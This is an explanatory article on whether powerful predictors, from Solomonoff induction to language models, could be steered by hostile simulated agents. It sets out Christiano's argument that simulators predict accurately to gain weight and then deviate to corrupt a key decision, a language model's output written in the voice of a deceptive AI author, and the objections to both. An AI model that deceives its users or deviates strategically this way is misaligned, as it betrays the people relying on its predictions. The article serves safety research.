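# Malign simulated agents in powerful predictive models

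## Universal priors, predictive models and simulated agents

A malign simulated agent is an agent with hostile goals that a predictive model simulates when it makes a prediction. The model needs no goals of its own. It takes in data, such as the opening of a document, and gives probabilities for what comes next. If the best explanation of the data includes an agent with goals, an accurate prediction has to reflect what that agent would do, so people who act on the prediction are acting on the agent's choices. AI safety researchers have analyzed this concern for two kinds of predictor: Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that weighs every computer program able to produce the data, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text.

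In the simplest case, a team gives a very capable language model the first page of a paper, dated next year, that announces a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend. The model has to predict the most probable continuation. Human researchers probably won't solve the problem within a year, so every explanation for the page is unlikely, and in some of them a deceptive AI wrote the paper to manipulate its readers. If those explanations are the most probable ones, the model outputs the deceptive AI's paper. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe this case in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and note that the model could do harm without being superintelligent itself. They compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should take because the researcher is doing their best to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would.

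In this scenario, only the author whose text the model predicts wants to deceive anyone. Explaining how this can happen requires some prediction theory.

### Log loss and Bayesian updating

A predictor here assigns a probability to each possible next observation. Its usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, this loss is measured in bits. A predictor loses one bit if it gave that observation a probability of one half, two bits if it gave it one quarter, and almost nothing if it was nearly certain of it.

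Log loss rewards honest probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor that gives heads a 70% chance loses 0.88 bits per toss on average, compared with 1 bit for one that gives 50% and 1.10 bits for one that gives 90%. The score has no term for what readers do with the forecast, which is why a system that minimises it can look safe.

A predictor that doesn't know the process behind its data can start with a list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight. After each observation, Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, if the hypotheses that a coin is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time start with equal weight, three heads in a row raise the second hypothesis's weight to about 85%. The forecast for the next toss is the weighted average of the two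 hypotheses' forecasts, which in this case is about 84% for heads.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves a bound on this procedure's loss. The average gives the data at least as much probability as any one hypothesis's prior weight times the probability that hypothesis gave them. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the best hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1024, the predictor's total loss is at most 10 bits greater than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence runs.

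But the guarantee covers only the total error. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that bounds of this type give no information about the error on any particular prediction. A predictor could be nearly perfect for a million observations and then make most of its allowed error on the next one. That hardly matters for predicting weather or coin tosses, but it matters a great deal if someone bases a high-stakes decision on that one answer.

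### The universal prior

Which hypotheses belong on the list, and with what weights? Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in 1964: put every computer program on it and let shorter programs weigh more. Rathmanner and Hutter write the resulting probability of a string of data $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a description of it. The program $p$ is a string of zeros and ones, and its length is the number of digits. The condition $U(p)=x*$ means that the program's output begins with $x$ and can continue in any way. The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer print $x$ if they lost digits from the end, so padding a program with extra digits does not increase a hypothesis's weight.

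$M(x)$ is also the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ when its input bits come from fair coin tosses. The tosses spell out any particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1024, and each additional bit in a program halves its weight. Given $x$, the predicted probability that the next symbol is $a$ is $M(a \mid x) = M(xa)/M(x)$.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101, and pretend that only three programs fit them. The lengths are invented for the example.

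| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 10 bits | 8/8192 | 0 |
| Alternate for eight digits, then print 1 forever | 12 bits | 2/8192 | 1 |
| Alternate for eight digits, then repeat 110 | 13 bits | 1/8192 | 1 |

The weights stand in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/11, about 73%, and gives 1 the remaining 27%. A 0 would leave only the alternation program, while a 1 would eliminate it and leave the other two programs with two thirds and one third of the weight. A 6-bit program that prints only zeros would have started with sixteen times the weight of the alternation program, but the second digit of the data would have eliminated it.

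The 12-bit program has predicted every observation so far perfectly, and it has a lower weight than the 10-bit program only because it is two bits longer. The extra bits specify when and how it departs from the pattern. The argument that the universal prior is malign relies on programs with this structure in which an agent inside the computation chooses when to depart.

Everything in the example depended on program lengths, which vary with the choice of universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complicated, some universal machine can print it from a one-bit program. They treat such machines as rigged and propose using only "natural" ones, which a short interpreter could run on an agreed reference machine, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on the reference machine. If two machines can each run the other's programs through a 300-bit interpreter,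 the length of a string's shortest program differs between them by at most 300 bits, so the weight of that program can differ by a factor of up to $2^{300}$. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior predicts well in the long run because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in its class, and that it isn't clear the preference for short programs adds anything. The long-run guarantee holds for almost any choice of weights, but whether one program outweighs another depends on that choice. Arguments that hostile programs would win, or that they would lose, therefore rely on specific weights that the guarantee does little to constrain.

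Solomonoff's ideal predictor also can't be run, and Sterkenburg adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show why. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by computing its probabilities at each step and choosing a digit to which it gave no more than one half. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that eventually learns every computable sequence can't itself be computable. Real systems could at best resemble Solomonoff's ideal, and whether they would share its faults is a separate dispute.

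### Predictive models and conditioning

A language model is a predictor that people can build. In its first phase of training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a model that had been through only this phase. The prompt began a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. The model continued the story with David weighing friendship against ambition and writing a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what each character believed and wanted.

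Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictive model more precisely as a system that has internal states representing aspects of the world, and a model of the "camera" that turns the world into data. For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events become web pages, which are then scraped and filtered into a training set. The system predicts what the camera would show. That any given language model works this way is an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible for large models, but they also list alternatives, such as a loose collection of heuristics.

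Conditioning such a model means giving it an observation, such as a prompt, and having it predict what else would be observed. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced the prompt, then predicts what else those states would produce. This inference runs backwards in time as well as forwards. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, the fact that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure was there yesterday.

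A user can condition a predictive model only on observations, not on facts. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a reasonable prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a research non-profit), the model wrote an introduction that claimed to offer a full solution. They had the text of a paper claiming to solve alignment, but they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

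Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can also act as conditioning, because the examples are evidence about what kind of text the model is predicting. Marks and colleagues find this view useful, but they think the strict version, that fine-tuning does nothing else, is too strong given the experimental results.

### Whose goals?

Talk of "agents inside predictors" runs together three situations that call for different remedies.

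A predictor may have goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn out to be, for instance, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy or a deceptive agent seeking power. Such a system might skew an early answer to make later data easier to predict, and no prompt would remove that motive. Marks and colleagues discuss a popular image of this idea, the masked shoggoth, in which the friendly assistant is a mask on an alien creature with an agenda.

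A predictor may instead represent an agent. The model that wrote David's scenes need not share his ambition. Marks and colleagues compare the model in this case to an operating system, or simulation engine, which no more puppets its characters than the laws of physics puppet people. If the prompt changes, David is gone. The deceptive author of the alignment paper is the same kind of simulated character, with greater skill and worse intentions.

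A program hypothesis may also contain an agent. Some programs on Solomonoff's list only generate a pattern, like the alternation above, while others compute a universe step by step from its laws and print observations from one part of it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents the universal prior this way, with a random program fixing the laws and the laws generating a history. If the laws allow life, the program has inhabitants, even though none are written into its code. The true explanation of human observations presumably contains agents too, namely humans, so containing agents is not itself a defect. A problem would arise if inhabitants of some other computed universe guessed that someone was using its output to make predictions and began to shape that output. A prompt can't remove their influence, which ends only when their program gets an observation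 wrong.

Malign simulated agents are agents that a predictor represents or that a program hypothesis contains. A predictor with hostile goals is a different problem, and solving it would not solve this one. A proof that a model only minimises log loss, for example, would not rule out the deceptive paper.

### Learners that imitate people with AI help

If predicting unknown authors is risky, one response is to predict trusted people instead, but unaided people can't answer the hardest questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes to address this with iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard problems out of answers to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the simplest version, imitative amplification, using an operation called Amp(M), in which a human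 answers a question with access to a model M. M is then trained to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, the human can use it to give better answers, so Amp(M) improves too, and M is trained to imitate the improved version.

Distillation is the training half of each round. The human with a helper is slow, because one answer may take many sub-questions and much of the person's time, so distillation trains a fast model to give the same answers directly. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* likens the amplified human to a chief executive who gets far more done by delegating to a large team. In that analogy, distillation would compress the executive and team into one new employee, and the executive could then hire many copies. When distillation is done by imitation, it is pure prediction, because the model has to predict how the human and helper would have answered a given question.

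HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's name for the ideal limit of the process, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on in a vast tree. Reaching this limit would require a perfect predictor over all possible questions, which according to Hubinger means infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The consultations must also end somewhere, or more than one pattern of answers will satisfy the definition. HCH is appealing because it consists entirely of humans, so whatever steers its answers should, with luck, also be human.

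Actual training would stop well short of the limit, and during it the learner would be predicting a human who had taken advice from an earlier version of the learner, rather than a human alone. If that earlier version gave weight to a hostile agent, the agent could influence the advice and, through it, the human's answer, which would become training data for the next round. Whether repeated imitation would remove this influence or pass it on is an open question for the whole approach.

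## How agents inside simple programs could influence the universal prior

The argument that hostile agents could influence Solomonoff induction comes from a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Christiano imagines a team that records a long string of bits from a camera, uses the universal prior to predict what the camera will record next, and makes economically significant decisions based on the prediction. The true explanation of the string is not especially short, because a program that computes the physics of our universe must also specify the planet, the camera, and how the camera turns light into bits. Other explanations could be as short, and Christiano argues that some of them contain agents who want to influence the team. The argument has six steps.

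1. Short programs compute rich worlds. Christiano expects that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with only two to four internal states can probably run a universe hospitable to life.
2. In some of these worlds, life evolves, and with it agents that have preferences. Given enough time, they spread and control much of their world.
3. The agents study their physics and discover that a short program would compute it. Short programs carry the most weight in the universal prior, so the agents realise that their own behaviour affects its predictions.
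4. A program that computes a world also needs an output rule, which determines the features of that world that it emits as data. The agents can't see the rule, but they can work out which rules are simple and look for ones whose output they can control.
5. They search other possible worlds for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions, and they arrange for their output to match the data that people in those places observe.
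6. Their program predicts those people's data correctly and gains weight as its rivals fail. At a moment of their choosing, the agents emit something else, so that the prediction leads to a decision they want.

Agents who follow this plan are simulators that reproduce another world's data to influence whoever predicts from it. The team with the camera didn't write these agents and has no reason to suspect them.

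The argument requires that, for some strings of data, the shortest program that generates the string does so by computing a reasoner who decides to reproduce it. Alien civilisations are only one possible source of such reasoners. The universal prior puts no limit on running time, so the reasoner can examine an enormous number of possible worlds before outputting the first bit. A short program can produce reasoners through evolution, because it has to contain only the laws of a world and its starting state.

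### Shortest programs that run through another world

It seems odd that the shortest description of a camera's output could involve another universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a restatement of Christiano's argument, illustrates the idea with an invented programming language called python^10. It is the same as Python, except that the computer deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly means typing ten p's, ten r's and so on, which takes 67 characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs text inside quotation marks as a normal program. A programmer can type just those four letters ten times each and put normal Python in the quotation marks, which takes 66 characters.

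Using exec saves only one character here, but the saving grows quickly with the length of the code. The detour through exec adds a fixed 44 characters, while the direct route adds nine for every letter of code. With 1,000 letters of code, the direct version is nearly 9,000 characters longer. Almost every shortest program in python^10 is therefore a Python program wrapped in exec. If the designers of python^10 had given it a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would not have that feature, because they would all run through exec.

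Xu then considers four programs that predict what a particular person will type next:

- simulate the person and their immediate surroundings;
- simulate the whole Earth and print what that person types;
- simulate the universe from its beginning and print what that person types;
- simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and print what the person types in their simulation.

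The list runs roughly from the least computation to the most, but program length doesn't follow the same order. The universal prior weights programs only by their length, and an instruction to repeat a step 10^100 times is shorter than an instruction to repeat it 73,918,264 times. The universe probably had simpler starting conditions than the Earth, so a program that computes the whole universe may be shorter than one that computes the Earth alone, even though it needs more digits to locate one person's typing.

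The fourth program resembles the detour through exec. If the other universe is simpler than ours, a program that goes through it could take fewer digits than one that goes directly, though critics dispute that it would. Part of the prediction would then depend on beings who can alter their simulation at any time.

### Finding an output rule and choosing the data

Xu uses our own world to illustrate an output rule that inhabitants can control. Solomonoff's list includes a program that computes this universe and, starting in 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could make that program print any message by moving iron around. They would have little reason to do so, because the rule takes so many digits to specify that the program has almost no weight.

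Simulators would look for simpler rules for reading output from their world. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, a rule that reads cells that were on at the start is simpler than one that reads cells elsewhere. Reading a cell's value directly is also simpler than reversing it. Inhabitants who wanted influence would therefore try to control the region around the original cells. They might need very little space, because a rule's weight in the prior falls so fast with its length that a few simple rules could account for most of the available influence.

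The rule also has to start late enough for the simulators to exist. A program can specify a very late starting time in few digits if the number is round. Alternatively, the rule could start after a short trigger pattern that would rarely occur by chance, so the inhabitants could prepare for as long as they liked.

The agents would never learn whether this worked, because nothing in their world records what the program prints. Christiano later told the argument as a story in which a civilisation discovers that its physics is a 22-state Turing machine. It has already simulated astronomical numbers of other civilisations and knows how often they define the universal prior with machines of this kind. It then sends its chosen data by every method it can think of that takes few resources, including high-energy experiments, giant structures and vast numbers of ordinary cameras. The universal prior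 contains a separate program for each way of reading out the same world, so the civilisation appears in many programs. Most of these print useless data and are eliminated by the first few real observations, but the plan needs only a few of the civilisation's guesses about the readout to be right.

nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) quotes Christiano's procedure for choosing which data to send. In it, the simulators list the places where someone uses the prior for important decisions. They weight each place by how much they care about it and how much weight the local version of the prior gives to the simulators' own world and output rule. Then they pick a place at random according to those weights and send the bits they expect people there to observe.

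### Importance weighting

Choosing targets this way gives the simulators the advantage of importance weighting, which Christiano calls the anthropic update. Suppose 1,024 equally common laboratories feed data to the universal prior, but only one will use the result to make a decision the simulators care about. An ordinary program that computes the laboratories' world and prints one laboratory's data needs 10 bits to specify which laboratory. The simulators' program saves those 10 bits because they send only the data of the laboratory that matters to them. The program immediately mispredicts the data from the other 1,023 laboratories, but the simulators have nothing to gain there.

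In general, let $x$ be the data observed so far, let $r(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary hypothesis gives to $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the simulators choose to send $x$. If the two programs are $K_r$ and $K_q$ bits long, leaving out any digits that act as random choices, then

$$\frac{\text{weight of the simulators' hypothesis}}{\text{weight of the ordinary hypothesis}} = 2^{K_r-K_q}\times\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}$$

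The first factor compares program lengths, and the second contains the effect of importance weighting. In the laboratory example, the second factor is 1,024.

Christiano adds that if $q$ is the true distribution of data across all the important uses of the prior, no other distribution can have a lower average log loss across those uses. Each new observation should therefore, on average, raise the logarithm of the simulators' weight relative to any rival, or leave it unchanged. This holds only if the simulators know $q$, which nobody could know exactly. It is also an average over places, and the simulators' program would predict badly for people they overlooked.

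This advantage is consistent with the theorems about how well the universal prior predicts. Xu points out that no method can beat the prior across all possible worlds, and that the simulators don't try to. They give up accuracy in worlds without life, or without anyone who uses the prior, to gain accuracy in the rest.

An ordinary program could in principle save the same bits by restricting itself to important data, but its code would have to define what counts as an important decision made with this version of the prior. The simulators' program doesn't need this definition, because the simulators can work out what matters by thinking. Christiano believes that describing the prior in its own programming language typically takes far more bits than specifying a world that produces life.

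Xu puts rough numbers on the quantities involved. They are guesses, and the conversions into bits show their scale.

| Quantity | Xu's estimate | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Program for a world with agents and an output rule | About 16 bytes, range 10 to 1,000 | 128, range 80 to 8,000 |
| Information in the observations behind an important decision | At least a megabyte | 8 million |
| Share of worlds whose version of the prior favours the simulators | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 |
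| Share of decisions that are important | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The 16-byte estimate has three parts. Hobbyists who compete to write the shortest programs have fitted the Game of Life into 6 bytes in one programming language, although other languages need up to 96. Xu uses the lowest figure because simulators can concentrate on versions of the prior in which the program for their world is short. A starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square takes 8 bytes, one bit for each cell, and a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals takes about 2. The size of the starting pattern is the weakest of these guesses. A 10-cell pattern in the Game of Life can grow forever, and a 12-cell pattern in a variant of the game can copy itself, but neither is anything like a civilisation.

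Multiplying the factors in the last two rows of the table, a million to a billion and a thousand, gives an importance weighting of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. This assumes that important decisions are equally common whichever version of the prior people use. The simulators' program could therefore be 30 to 40 bits longer than an ordinary program that fits the data equally well and still have the same weight.

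Importance weighting shortens the description by only 30 to 40 bits, or four or five bytes, which could not offset the length of even a 16-byte program for a world. But the ordinary explanation also has to specify a world, along with the digits that locate a camera in it. Which explanation gets more weight depends on the difference between their total lengths, so that reduction could decide the outcome only if the totals are close.

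The megabyte of data supports the argument less than it first appears. Xu reasons that any program that survives the observations must be at least a million bytes long, so a world of 10 to 1,000 bytes takes up a tiny share of that length and leaves plenty of room to specify simulators who care about this particular decision. But a long string doesn't always need a long program, since a few bits suffice to print a million alternating digits. The share also doesn't matter much. If two programs are each about a million bytes long and one is 1,000 bytes longer than the other, the longer one's weight is still smaller by a factor of $2^{8000}$. Xu concedes that this part of the estimate may have the reasoning backwards. It still establishes that the data are complicated enough that a program containing a civilisation isn't ruled out from the start by its length.

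Xu also describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all civilisations. Most civilisations could be too complicated to matter or have no interest in other worlds. A single interested civilisation would be enough if its program were short compared with the others that fit the data.

### Choosing the moment to deviate

Simulators gain nothing until someone acts on a false prediction. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the prior that would give them this opportunity. People build a predictor, feed it a string of bits from a sensor, and arrange for the next bits to come from a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. They would then learn from the prediction what that person would conclude.

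Suppose that programs containing simulators hold 60% of the weight at that point and the true explanation holds 40%. Both have predicted every bit correctly so far. The person's answer will begin with 0, but the simulators emit 1, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 60%. When the real answer arrives, the simulators' programs lose all their weight, and the predictor's total loss grows by about 1.3 bits, which is negligible over millions of observations. But if the team acted on the prediction without waiting for the person to finish, the simulators have already had their effect.

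Xu's example of a decision worth corrupting is which program to write and run next. The simulators could supply a program with their values, or one that recreates the simulators themselves in the users' world. Christiano once suggested a plan that would be an even larger target: as a last resort, a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct the goals of a system that controls the entire future. Xu expects those goals would probably be some simulators' goals, since few decisions could matter more to them.

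Christiano thinks that some civilisations would keep making accurate predictions indefinitely, but that most would have an agenda and would eventually deviate to advance it, giving up some of their weight.

### Whether turning malign makes a program longer

In the earlier example of alternating bits, the program that departed from the pattern was two bits longer than the one that kept to it. This suggests a general objection. A program that predicts correctly for a million observations and then turns malign must contain everything an honest predictor contains, plus an instruction to switch. It should always be longer, so honest programs should always outweigh it.

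Xu replies that the simulators' program specifies the laws of a world, a starting state and a rule such as "print this cell every so many steps, beginning at this time". The inhabitants devise the plan to turn, so the program needs no instruction for it and would be exactly as long if they never carried it out. Christiano compared the objection to arguing that the shortest program for the universe must be longer than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997, because simulating the universe involves simulating the Earth in 1997. That argument fails because a short set of laws can generate the Earth of 1997 along with everything else, whereas describing that planet in that year from scratch could take far more digits.

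The reply defeats the objection as it stands. The objection depends on an honest program made by removing the malign program's final instruction, and no such program exists. Deleting part of the simulators' program would produce a different world, not a more honest predictor. Some honest program might still be shorter for other reasons, but showing that would require comparing actual programs.

However, if only one civilisation in 1,000 would try to influence the prior, the hypothesis that a particular one does carries a penalty of 10 bits. Christiano considers this penalty significant but not a huge deal. By Xu's estimates, it would cancel a quarter to a third of the bits gained by importance weighting.

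### Whether rival simulators would cancel out

If one civilisation can influence the universal prior, so can many, and they won't all want the same thing. For every group of simulators that pushes a decision one way, another might push equally hard the other way. All of them could foresee the stalemate, so none would bother to try.

Xu doubts that the forces would balance. Each extra bit in a civilisation's program halves that civilisation's weight, so if the simplest civilisation's program is 10 bits shorter than the next one's, the simplest has 1,024 times as much influence. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions, so fewer would compete seriously over any one decision.

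A stalemate isn't inevitable even among civilisations of equal weight. Xu imagines 100 such civilisations that each act with 1% probability, so that each can expect a hundredth of the gains. If they choose independently, the chance that exactly one acts is 37%, that none does is 37%, and that two or more collide is 26%. Acting only 1% of the time reduces a civilisation's weight by about 7 bits. The civilisations can't communicate, so the scheme works only if each expects the others to follow the same reasoning and doesn't cheat. Xu also mentions acausal trade, in which parties who can only predict one another's behaviour keep to a bargain they would have struck if they could talk. That is the most speculative part of the reply, but the imbalance in weights doesn't depend on it.

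The objection also relies on the wrong standard for safety. If several civilisations try to manipulate the same prediction, the team with the camera gets a mixture of their false answers, which is no better than a single false answer. If they all abstain, the first civilisation to change course can manipulate the prior without competition. Christiano argues that competition limits the returns from manipulation, but that new civilisations would keep joining until it was no longer worthwhile. By then, simulators would already hold a large majority of the weight.

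### Whether simulation would cost too much

A program's running time does not affect its weight, but it matters to the simulators inside the program. To carry out the plan, they would have to survey other possible worlds, find those where people use the universal prior, and work out what data those people would see. They could instead use that computing power for things they care about directly.

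Xu treats the amount of resources this would take as an empirical question, but notes that it is roughly fixed, while the number of worlds to influence is large. Christiano likewise suggests that a civilisation could do the computation once and send the results through many output channels. Some worlds would also have far more computing power than others, and their inhabitants might find it easy to study simpler worlds. If even a small share of capable civilisations took part, it would not matter how many resources the others would need.

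A more serious difficulty is data that depend on the exact details of history. A camera on a city street records particular people at particular moments. A simulation that got the history slightly wrong would soon show the wrong faces, and its program would lose weight before the important decision. Christiano conceded that this could make the universal prior benign once it has real data. He didn't think it would protect an AI that only reasons about what the universal prior would predict, because such an AI would be no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulation had the history exactly right.

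As a defence, Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine which version of the prior to use. Simulators without enough compute to reproduce that history wouldn't know which version to target, and would lose most of their importance weighting. The defence would fail if some civilisation found precise histories easy to compute, or if civilisations favoured by different versions agreed to help one another.

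nostalgebraist raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no simulator can run a world in which someone uses it exactly. The simulators would have to study people who use some computable approximation instead. Any approximation worth influencing would run the simulators' own program among others, so their simulation would contain a slower copy of itself. It could never catch up with the present. By the time it showed someone reading the simulators' output, that output would lie in the simulators' past and they could no longer change it. An approximation built for practical use would probably also favour fast programs, which theirs is not.

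A reply to nostalgebraist draws an analogy with ten experts who advise a government. One of them can guess and exploit how the government decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Simulators could similarly reason about their targets without simulating them in full. nostalgebraist agrees that such a shortcut may exist but objects that presentations of the argument assume it without explaining how it would work. The objection is fair, because step 6 requires the simulators to predict a distant decision accurately enough to know which false answer would serve them, and none of the estimates above accounts for how hard that is.

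The simulators also need a reason to believe that someone will use the prior. Xu observes that if every civilisation recognised the danger and refused to base decisions on the universal prior, nobody would gain by manipulating it. This shared refusal would break down if some civilisation failed to notice the danger, or had so much computing power that it began making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone there thought of the idea.

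## Whether their programs would outweigh the true explanation

Simulators can influence a prediction only if their programs hold a substantial share of the weight. Weight depends on program length, so the dispute is about how many bits each of two hypotheses needs in total. The direct hypothesis computes our universe and reads the data from one camera in it. The simulators' hypothesis computes another universe, whose inhabitants send that camera's data through an output rule they control.

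| Cost in bits | Direct hypothesis | Simulators' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Ours | Theirs |
| Starting conditions | Ours | Theirs |
| Reading out the data | A pointer to one camera or dataset | An output rule the inhabitants can control |
| Deciding to try | Nothing | More bits the fewer civilisations try |
| Choosing the target | Nothing, because the pointer settles it | More bits the less likely they are to pick this camera |

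Each extra bit in one hypothesis's total halves its weight relative to the other. Both programs have to compute a world that can support life, so Christiano treats the first two rows as roughly equal. The pointer takes many bits because the laws of physics contain no term for a camera. It has to specify, in terms of the raw physical state, which piece of matter holds the data, when to start reading, and how to turn that matter's condition into zeros and ones.

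Christiano supposed, purely for illustration, that the pointer takes 1,000 bits to specify and a rule the inhabitants can control takes 600. If one civilisation in 1,000 tries, that adds 10 bits. If the chance that they pick this camera is one in $2^{50}$, their total is 660 bits, 340 fewer than the pointer's, so their programs outweigh the true explanation. If the chance is one in $2^{500}$, their total is 1,110 bits, 110 more than the pointer's, so they don't.

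### Whether the inhabitants could find a rule to control

In 2021 the AI researcher Michael Cohen replied to Christiano's post, and the two had a long exchange. Cohen's main objection was that the inhabitants could not know their world's output rule, so effort and intelligence would not help them do better than chance.

Cohen pictured a Turing machine that computes a world on two work tapes and writes its data to a separate output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so the world's inhabitants could not learn its contents by experiment. What the machine writes depends on its internal state and on the digits it currently sees on the work tapes and on a tape of random input. With ten states and three tapes there are 80 possible situations. In each one the machine can write 0, 1 or nothing, which allows $3^{80}$ sets of output instructions, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. In Cohen's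 version of the prior, all of these sets are equally likely, whatever instructions run the world. The inhabitants might discover that one state organises all their physics, but they would have no reason to think that this state also writes the output, or that building a huge beacon would be more likely to affect the output than anything else they tried.

For every machine that writes a 1, an equally likely machine writes a 0 in its place. Cohen also concluded from this symmetry that inhabitants who want the next digit to be 1 have no reason to prefer one action over another.

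Christiano replied that the simulated agents care about what follows a particular string. Suppose they want people who have observed 0100 to expect a 1, so they send 01001. If they have 0 and 1 swapped, the program prints 10110, and the first real observation eliminates it. Their surviving programs print 1 as the next digit. Having to guess the convention halves the weight of their programs, but it also halves the weight of the direct hypothesis.

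The simulated agents also don't have to guess a single rule correctly, since they can target many output rules at once and ignore the ones that nobody could control. Christiano also pointed out that none of Cohen's $3^{80}$ rules would read a camera's data, so the direct hypothesis needs a far more elaborate machine. If the physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data might be stored in the magnetisation of part of a moving hard drive, a pattern that means something only because of how people designed the drive. A civilisation that knew its physics could instead make one cell follow the chosen sequence over successive steps, which is much easier to describe. Christiano challenged Cohen to name any rule for reading a camera that was simpler than every rule a civilisation could control. Christiano conceded that a camera on an early Earth exists sooner and has fewer interesting structures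 around it to distinguish it from, but he considered these advantages small.

Cohen conceded that the inhabitants know their output should be simple relative to their world. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, they make it slightly more likely that the string appears in the output. He still thought that their control would be extremely limited and imprecise. But his concession and Christiano's point about flipped digits both shift the dispute from whether control is possible to how many bits it would take.

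### The price of trying and of choosing a target

Christiano argued that civilisations could use fewer resources on average by making the attempt with only 1% probability, which would reduce their programs' weight by about 7 bits. Cohen objected that this reduces the expected benefit in the same proportion as the expected resources. Similarly, someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing from a 1% chance of buying them, which costs $1 on average and provides an average of one hundredth of a pair.

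Christiano answered that influence is not proportional to weight. If the simulators outweigh the direct hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they hold 99.9% of the total weight. If they then act only half the time, the ratio falls to 500 to 1 and they still hold 99.8%. If they act 1% of the time, the ratio is 10 to 1 and they hold 91%, while using a hundredth of the resources. This argument works only if they start far ahead and have no strong rivals. If the two weights are close, losing 7 bits, a factor of 128, would remove nearly all their influence.

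The deepest disagreement was about the last row of the table. Cohen pointed out that the simulators also have to specify this particular camera, because they send data for many targets and only a fraction of their weight goes to any one. They lose less weight this way than the direct hypothesis does only because of importance weighting. But a program could apply that weighting itself by searching possible worlds for data on which important decisions depend and printing those data. It would have the same advantage, with no inhabitants who might later deviate. If this program is shorter than the simulators' program, most of the weight goes to a hypothesis that keeps predicting accurately.

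Christiano thought the search program would be longer than the simulators' program. He found it extremely likely that some pattern a civilisation could engineer would be easier to specify than an important prediction, and he argued that the search program would also have to describe the universal prior in its own programming language. Cohen replied that the simulators face the same overhead, since advanced life can arise only in worlds that can support general computation. He saw no reason why such worlds should produce life more readily than they produce a simple computation like this search.

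Cohen then gave numerical ranges for his view, which he was 50% confident would contain the estimates he would reach after an hour's thought.

| Requirement | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program has not yet started printing | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to send data weighted by importance | 15 | 8 to 35 |
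| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| **Total for the simulators** | **96** | |
| **A program that searches for important data itself** | **30** | 18 to 100 |

On the central estimates, the search program is 66 bits shorter than the simulators and outweighs them by a factor of $2^{66}$. The 5 bits for deviating reflect a guess that 31 out of 32 civilisations trying to control their output would be trying to survive. These civilisations would believe that someone was running their world and would stop running it after an error, so they would see a deliberate false prediction as suicide. Christiano thought this was mistaken, because nobody runs all these programs and users of the prior would only reason about them.

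The gap depends heavily on how a program finds the simulators' message. Christiano suggested replacing the first three rows with a program that scans many worlds for a conspicuous pattern that a civilisation could have built. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. His first guess was that scanning for such messages and scanning for important data would differ by at most 8 to 15 bits. If the simulators get the full 15-bit advantage, their scan takes 15 bits and the two decisions bring their total to 35, only 5 more than the search program. Christiano also argued that a scan for deliberately built patterns would mostly avoid the fourth row, because it would find only civilisations that had already decided to send something. Without that row the simulators' total is 20 bits, 10 fewer than the search program, so either side could win within the range of Cohen's own guesses.

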